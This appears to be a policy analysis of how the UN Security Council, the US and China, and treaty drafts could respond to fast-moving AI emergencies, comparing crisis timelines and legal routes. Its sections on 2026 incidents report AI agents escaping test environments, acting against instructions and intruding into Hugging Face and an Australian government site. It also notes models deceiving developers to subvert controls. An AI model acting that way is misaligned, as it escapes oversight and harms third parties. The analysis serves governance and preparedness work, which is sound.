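Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States. He said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that each government should make laws for its own people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the approach of China's president, Xi Jinping.

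The United States did not refuse all cooperation. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had described talks with allies about coordinating responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

Russia's deputy ambassador put human control of AI first but wanted national governments to decide how to ensure it, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the meeting. On this point Russia was closer to the United States than to France. A binding resolution on AI would take that decision away from national governments, and either Russia or the United States could veto it.

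China sounded more willing to accept international rules. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). But these remarks were about access to AI as much as its safety, and a country can support global governance without wanting the Council to be in charge of it. In 2020 China had questioned whether the Council should deal even with a pandemic.

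France argued that AI was the Council's business because it gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, agreed that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council". The French argument is strongest for misuse, since the Council already treats terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction as threats to the peace. It applies less to a system that escapes its operators' control without anyone intending harm.

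The Council returned to AI on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods of checking their risks, and independent oversight. Much of his speech was about weapons. In September 2025 he had repeated his call for a binding agreement by 2026 on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The week before the debate, about 100 countries had tried and failed to start negotiations on such an agreement in Geneva.

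### How long the news took

The September briefing followed a real but limited loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The agents had acted against their instructions, and Bengio told the Council they had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human".

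Both companies published accounts of the incident. In September, as the General Assembly was opening, the UN's scientific panel described it in a paper on the risks of AI agents. The Council discussed it on 23 September, eight to twelve weeks after the incident began, at a high-level meeting France had planned for the week when ministers were in New York. That was the Council's first meeting on this kind of risk, so the members had not held an emergency meeting on the incident in July or August.

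They had little reason to. Both companies are American, so the United States could investigate under its own laws, and no government needed permission to use force or impose sanctions. Hugging Face defended itself with the help of a Chinese AI model, which Delangue said had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. The incident is therefore a better guide to the earlier stage, when governments learn that something has gone wrong, than to how fast the Council can authorize anything. In March 2026, the Council took about five days to condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbors, with a draft ready and most members in favor. An incident of that length could be over before the members had agreed on a text, even if they were told on the first day.

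A second case involved a foreign government and took longer to emerge. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that held health statistics. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made this public in New York about three months later, on 23 September, while the Council was meeting. Australia itself had learned of it late.

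OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in another incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during tests. Both companies disclosed what had happened, but no worldwide treaty required them to notify an international body or gave them a deadline for doing so. Governments, by contrast, must notify the WHO of serious disease outbreaks, although the three countries worst hit by Ebola sent it misleading figures in 2014.

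### Five gaps

Two weeks before the briefing, the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* set out why the Council has trouble dealing with AI. The center, which is part of New York University, identified five gaps:

1. The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI risks.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm.
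4. It has not worked out when an AI danger amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

The missing expertise would matter most at the start of a crisis. On Ebola, the Council could rely on the WHO for case numbers. On Syria's chemical weapons, it had the OPCW, whose inspectors could visit sites and test samples. No comparable agency can enter an AI company, examine a system and tell the Council whether its operators still control it. Council members would depend on what the company chose to disclose and what its government passed on. Most leading AI companies are based in the United States and China, so that government would often have a veto.

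The General Assembly's scientific panel could supply some of the missing advice, but the Center on International Cooperation found that the Council had no systematic way to use it. The panel's account of the July incident came out weeks after the event, which is reasonable for a scientific assessment but too slow for an emergency. On 18 November a new informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security met for the first time, according to UN News. The Council's informal groups on other subjects consist mostly of members' own diplomats. A group of that kind can keep members better informed before a crisis, but it cannot carry out inspections.

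### When is an AI danger a threat to the peace?

The Council could legally find that an AI system is a threat to the peace under Article 39, but how its members would decide remains unsettled. The Center on International Cooperation explains that the Council was designed for identifiable actors, conduct that can be attributed to them, and threats its members would recognize.

Some cases fit this design. If a government used AI to attack another country's power grid, or a terrorist group used it to make a biological weapon, the Council could treat the attack or the weapon as the threat, much as it would if no AI were involved.

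An AI system that had escaped its operators' control would be harder to classify as a threat to the peace. The closest precedent is resolution 2177, in which the Council found that the Ebola outbreak threatened the peace, although no government had intended it. But by then more than 2,500 people had died, and Russia still wanted wording that limited the finding to that outbreak. With AI, members might have to decide before anyone was hurt, based on test results that experts interpreted differently. The Council does act before harm occurs when it restricts the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but governments broadly agree on what those weapons can do.

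Members would also have to agree on how serious the danger must be. The July incident was a crime against a company, and the Australian one crossed a border but reached only a website. It would be hard to call either a threat to international peace. A system that copied itself across the computers of many countries and disabled their hospitals would surely be one. The permanent members have not said where between these extremes they would set the threshold.

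The Council's decisions bind states, so a resolution to shut down a system would have to order the government with authority over the company to do it. If that government were the United States or China, it could veto the resolution. A government that agreed with the resolution could usually shut the system down under its own laws without waiting for the Council. The finding would matter more once a system was running in several countries, some of them unwilling to act.

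The Center on International Cooperation wants the Council to clarify how AI relates to Article 39, hold regular briefings and make better use of its existing expert bodies. It does not expect a new committee or agenda item, because the permanent members do not agree on one. Clarification could save some time, because members might not have to argue first about whether the subject belonged in the Council. But members could then argue about whether an incident met a precise threshold, as they did over the words "significant non-performance" in the case of Iran. A precise threshold might also exclude the kind of incident that actually occurred. A general statement that losing control of an AI system can threaten international peace would be easier to apply, although it would not oblige any permanent member to vote in line with it during an emergency.

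### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 26 September, three days after the Council's briefing, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, following a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

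China's one-page statement gave few details. The announcements left open what counts as an incident, how soon one side must tell the other, who answers a call, and whether companies must first report to their own governments. The last point may decide whether the channel is useful, because if a company takes months to tell its government that its AI agent has broken into a public website, that government cannot warn the other any sooner.

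Each government also has reasons to keep quiet. Reporting an incident would reveal to a rival what a leading system can do and where its safeguards are weak, and the rival might use the report to assign blame, as the United States did with China over COVID-19. But if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's military or power networks, both governments would have a strong interest in quickly establishing that it was an accident.

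The channel has practical advantages over the Council. The two governments, which have the most advanced AI industries, can talk privately and within hours, without needing nine votes. They could also agree on a plan for the Council to make binding, as Russia and the United States did over Syria's chemical weapons in 2013. But Russia and the United States already had a treaty that defined the weapons and an agency ready to inspect them.

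## An AI emergency that unfolds within weeks

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not do enough damage for any government to ask for sanctions or the use of force, but a more dangerous incident might lead governments to ask for either. They could need the Security Council's authorization if AI agents spread beyond their developer's control, if a developer is about to train or use a system that other states judge too dangerous, or if a state refuses to stop such a project.

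| Situation | Measure that would need authorization | Who could carry it out | Would a permanent member be the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents spread beyond their developer's control | Cutting off or disabling servers in a country whose government will not act | Network operators, cloud companies, national cyber agencies | Not necessarily |
| A developer prepares a dangerous system | A binding order to its government to stop the work | The developer's own government | Probably |
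| A state refuses to stop a project | Sanctions, a blockade or attacks on data centers | A few states with strong armed forces or cyber units | Possibly, or an ally of one |

Escaped AI agents could be running on servers in dozens of countries. RAND, an American research organization, built a crisis exercise around a worse case, in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. The Council would matter if a government could not or would not shut down the agents on its territory. Article 41 covers communications, so the Council could require all states to disconnect a data center there. It could also authorize some states to disable the machines remotely, which might otherwise violate the host country's sovereignty.

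Other states have no right to enter a company's offices abroad and stop a training run. They would have to persuade the company's government to intervene, or get the Council to order that government to do so. The United States or China could veto such an order.

If a government refused to stop a project, or was running it itself, the Council's response would depend on whether that government had close allies among the permanent members. The Council could treat an isolated state as it treated Iraq in 1990, but a close ally of a permanent member could expect the kind of protection Russia gave Syria.

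### Months, weeks or days

The main reason to expect fast change is that AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, starts from an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

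These forecasts concern months and years, not weeks. Six months of progress at the historical rate would take three months at double that rate. Fitting it into six weeks would require more than four times the historical rate, which is above METR's range. Progress might become that fast once AI takes over most of the research.

The forecasters warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modeling errors. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of the acceleration they now estimate below 4 percent. They have also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

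Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to spread more slowly, because people and organizations take time to change. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

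Their argument is persuasive about hospitals, offices and laws, which new software cannot change overnight, but less reassuring about an escaped agent, which needs only computers and a network connection. The July agents did all their damage at Hugging Face in five days. Such incidents are better evidence that a crisis could unfold within weeks than forecasts of a sudden leap in AI's abilities are. Other governments could also have little time to stop a developer's planned system, simply because they might learn of it late.

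### A six-week window

Suppose a measure stops being useful 42 days after the first signs of danger. The table gives figures from earlier crises for the five stages of a Council response. It is an illustration, not a forecast. No single crisis produced all the figures in any column, and stages can overlap.

| Stage | Fastest | Typical | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the crisis | 0 (Kuwait) | 30 (COVID-19) | 139 (Ebola) |
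| Getting it on the agenda | 0 (Kuwait) | 1 (East Timor) | 70 (COVID-19) |
| Negotiating a text | 2 (French-led force in Rwanda) | 16 (Strait of Hormuz) | 97 (COVID-19) |
| Voting | 0 (Syria, April 2018) | 1 (Strait of Hormuz) | 11 (Iran sanctions) |
| Putting the means in place | 0 (French-led force in Rwanda) | 5 (East Timor) | 69 (UN force in Rwanda, a tenth of its strength) |
| **Total days** | **2** | **53** | **386** |
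| **Days left out of 42** | **40** | **None: 11 days late** | **None: 344 days late** |

The Hormuz talks lasted 16 days and ended in a veto, so they don't show how long it takes to adopt a resolution. But the Council took about as long over Syria's chemical weapons, adopting a resolution 17 days after France announced a draft.

Recognizing the crisis takes more than half of the typical total. The other four stages take 23 days, so the typical response would arrive in time only if governments agreed on the danger within 19 days. In 2026 about three months passed before Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website.

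Only three of the seven authorizations of force in the record, those for Korea, East Timor and Libya, came within 42 days. The Council imposed sanctions or similar measures within that time in five cases, over Kuwait, Libya, Kosovo and Rwanda and after the September 11 attacks, although the arms embargo on Rwanda came on day 41. But sanctions take time to work, and a data center can keep running while foreign banks freeze its owner's accounts.

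All these counts assume that nobody uses a veto. In four of the fourteen crises compared earlier, a veto or the threat of one kept the Council from authorizing any coercive action. If the measure were aimed at the United States or China, that country could veto it, and even the counts in the fastest column would not apply.

### Ways to act without a new Council vote

Governments that could not wait for the Council would have five other ways to act. The table's ratings are rough judgments, which the rest of the section explains.

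| Route | Speed | Legitimacy | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company shutdown or domestic law | Hours to days | Strong at home, none abroad | Low, because the company can restart the system |
| US–Chinese agreement | Days if a text is ready | Strong between the two, weaker for states left out | Moderate; each side has reason to check the other's claims |
| Coalition | Days for sanctions, longer for force | Good for sanctions, poor for force | Moderate; members may rely on the same intelligence |
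| One state acting alone | Hours to days if it has prepared | Weakest | Highest, because nobody else checks the evidence |
| Advance authorization | As fast as its deadlines allow | Strong if the states it binds agreed to it | Depends on the trigger |

### Shutting a system down at home

A developer that still controls the computers running an AI system can switch it off at once. Making sure the developer notices the danger and tells its government is harder. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate emergency containment if needed. An incident would be any event that weakens the developer's formal case that its system does not threaten national security, so a worrying test result could count.

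Existing laws mostly do not classify an event as an AI incident until it has caused harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models. Under SB 53, copying a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) out of a company is a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The researchers found only one kind of incident that does not require confirmed harm, a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert controls.

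China is also preparing for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, and the authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

Shutting a system down domestically is the best first response to escaped agents, and often to a reckless developer, because it is quick and mistakes are easy to correct. But it can come too late. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Domestic law also cannot stop a project that the government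 wants to continue.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that the United States and China will accept binding rules before a crisis. The United States can regulate its own companies and sees no reason to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. The report therefore recommends writing "off-the-shelf" treaties, with agreed red lines, that governments could adopt quickly once a crisis had changed their minds.

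Most of the report's examples are rules that followed a disaster. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 led to treaties on nuclear accidents that September. That was fast for diplomacy, but the treaties did not help contain the reactor. Wilkinson and colleagues also expect a crisis to weaken vetoes. The Council's record gives little support for this, since Russia kept using its veto over Syria as the death toll rose.

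A text drafted in advance could still save time. Russia and the United States took five days to agree on a framework for Syria's chemical weapons, but they already had a treaty and an inspectorate to work with, and neither exists for AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would create both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition governed by an executive council. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. A technical body would track AI chips and inspect data centers. The draft sets much shorter deadlines than most treaties do:

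| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A government acknowledges a complaint about its conduct | 36 hours |
| It explains itself | 5 days |
| It admits inspectors, once the executive council has approved an inspection | 24 hours |
| An emergency change to the limits stays in force without the council's approval | 30 days |

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the MIRI draft, allows up to ten days for an explanation. Under the draft, a complaint could lead to an inspection in about six days if its council approved it immediately. But the United States and China could each refuse to approve an inspection of their own sites, which would protect them much as the veto does in the Security Council. The draft partly compensates by placing inspectors from both countries at larger training runs.

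Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. By that estimate, the American companies would lose around a quarter of their lead in a six-week pause. That is a substantial loss, but a government facing a serious warning might accept it, especially if its rival paused too.

### A coalition

The sanctions on Russia in February 2022 show that governments can act together within days if they have prepared. Their most obvious tool against a dangerous AI project would be to stop selling AI chips and the machines that make them, since only a few countries produce either. This would slow the project's growth over months but do little within six weeks, because the project could keep using the chips it already had.

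Governments would also struggle to form a coalition against the country most likely to be the problem. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many governments have become less willing to support strict rules because they worry about access to the most advanced AI. Most of these systems come from the United States or China, so governments that sanctioned either country could lose access to its systems.

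If the coalition used force, it would face the objection NATO faced over Kosovo. Agreement among several governments makes their judgment more credible, but it does not replace the Council's authorization.

### One state acting alone

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known argument for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that when a state sees a rival close to dominating the world through AI, it will disable the rival's project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centers. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing ahead. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

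The MIRI draft would turn a similar threat into a treaty right. A member with "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging the project and destroying its hardware by military force. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would then decide alone whether to act, and would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The executive council would review the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

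Scher and colleagues base this right on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which is a weak basis because the article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. States that signed the treaty could consent in advance to action on their own territory. Their agreement could not legalize an attack on a country that had not signed, because Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over those in other treaties.

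The draft cites as precedents Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Both operations did real damage, and the American air strikes came only nine days after the first Israeli ones. But a year after the strikes, international inspectors still had no access to Iran's highly enriched uranium. An AI model would be easier to hide than uranium, because its owner could copy it to another data center before an attack. Sabotage might gain some weeks, but it would risk war if the target had nuclear weapons.

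### The case for waiting

A slow procedure gives governments time to find out that an alarm is false. In early 2003 the United States and Britain told the Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction and sought its backing for an invasion. Most members wanted to give UN inspectors more time, and the Council refused to approve the war. The two governments invaded anyway and found no stockpiles.

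Claims about AI could be just as hard to check. Somani and colleagues note that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. A country that is behind in AI also has a reason to call the leading country's system dangerous, and the leading country has a reason to call it safe. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Donald Trump telling the General Assembly in September that whoever wins in superintelligence "wins". After that remark, China could easily see an American warning about a Chinese system as an attempt to win.

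Sinha doubts the warnings and argues that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern. By Sinha's count, safety fears have dominated the AI debate at least once a year since 2023. If governments had responded to each alarm with binding laws, they might have stopped useful work needlessly, and people might have been slower to believe the next warning.

Delay protects against such mistakes only if someone uses the time to check the facts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Council members spent weeks arguing over whether a resolution should mention the World Health Organization, and learned nothing about the virus from the argument. An inspection within 24 hours would guard against a false alarm better than six weeks of drafting.

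Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A company that paused training for two weeks would lose money and perhaps some of its lead, but it could then resume. Bombing a data center could kill people and start a war. Governments should therefore accept weaker evidence for a short pause than for sanctions, and demand very strong evidence for force. The case of Iraq is a good reason to delay a war, but it gives governments little reason to let a training run continue while inspectors travel to the site.

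### Who would pull the trigger?

Advance authorization would need an agreed way to recognize an emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* describes recognition as more an institutional problem than a technical one, because someone must have the authority to decide that an incident has become international.

Gomez and colleagues propose three conditions that would lead to international escalation before anyone confirms harm: an AI helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights leave the company, or the developer loses control. The idea comes partly from the World Health Organization's rules, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. They tested all eight of their criteria on ten real and structured incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and the criteria screened out the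 other three.

Under the framework, the incident chosen to represent loss of control, in which an autonomous agent acted strategically against its developers' aims, produced only an alert. The framework excludes a case of military AI targeting because it follows existing laws that exempt military systems. Under such a rule, a government that refused to stop a dangerous project could avoid scrutiny by handing the project to its armed forces.

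Deadlines would have to be much shorter than those in the clause for restoring sanctions on Iran. That clause allowed 30 days after a complaint, which would leave 12 days of a six-week window even if the complaint came on the first day. The 35-day dispute procedure that was supposed to come first would use up the rest. MIRI's deadlines of 36 hours, five days and 24 hours are closer to what an AI emergency would need, but they depend on inspectors already knowing where the data centers are.

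Some of this preparation does not need a treaty. Chatham House suggests that international organizations write protocols they could activate without waiting for governments to agree, and that the UN's technology office could draft one for AI incidents that cross borders. Wilkinson and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to have formal crisis powers, with the conditions for using them set in advance. These steps could shorten the 30 days it takes to recognize the danger in the typical case, but they would not give anyone the right to act in another country.

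### Binding the states with a veto

China and Russia accepted automatic sanctions in 2015 because the sanctions would apply to Iran. But an authorization covering the most advanced AI would have to bind the United States and China, and either could veto the resolution creating it. The United States already opposes any pause in development.

The permanent members might more easily agree on rules that apply only to other countries. The Council could decide in advance to sanction any state outside the five that ignored a finding that its AI project was dangerous. It could then act quickly against an isolated government, but the rule would not cover the countries where most advanced AI is built. Other governments would also see the rule as one more privilege for the five, and could reasonably ask why they should submit to inspections from which the leading AI powers are exempt.

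Escaped agents are a more promising place to start. Every permanent member could be a victim, and none would have to give up a project it valued. A resolution could require each government to disconnect any known copies on its territory within a few days of a confirmed loss of control. The United States and China would still have to let somebody else confirm the loss of control, and might fear exposing a company's secrets or a military system. But agreeing to remove software that nobody controls is a much smaller concession than letting a rival stop a training run.

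To cover the training runs themselves, the two countries would have to accept the same limits. The MIRI draft imposes these limits by reversing the default, as the Iran clause did. It bans the largest training runs and requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before medium-sized ones begin. If the inspectors disagree, the run does not start, so each country gives up its freedom to go ahead alone in return for the power to stop the other.

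Technology could make the default harder to evade. Scher and colleagues mention two such controls but leave them out of their main draft: chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centers. With these controls, a government could not keep a project running just by denying that the condition for stopping it had been met, as Russia and China deny that the Iran sanctions returned. But a false alarm, a hostile government or a hacker could then shut down computers that hospitals and banks depend on.

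A temporary measure would be a smaller commitment for both governments. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits on training immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Thirty days would cover most of a six-week emergency without imposing a permanent restriction on either country's companies. However, another clause gives each country a veto over the technical body's decisions, and the draft does not make clear whether the veto applies during those 30 days. If it does, either government could cancel an emergency limit on the day it took effect.
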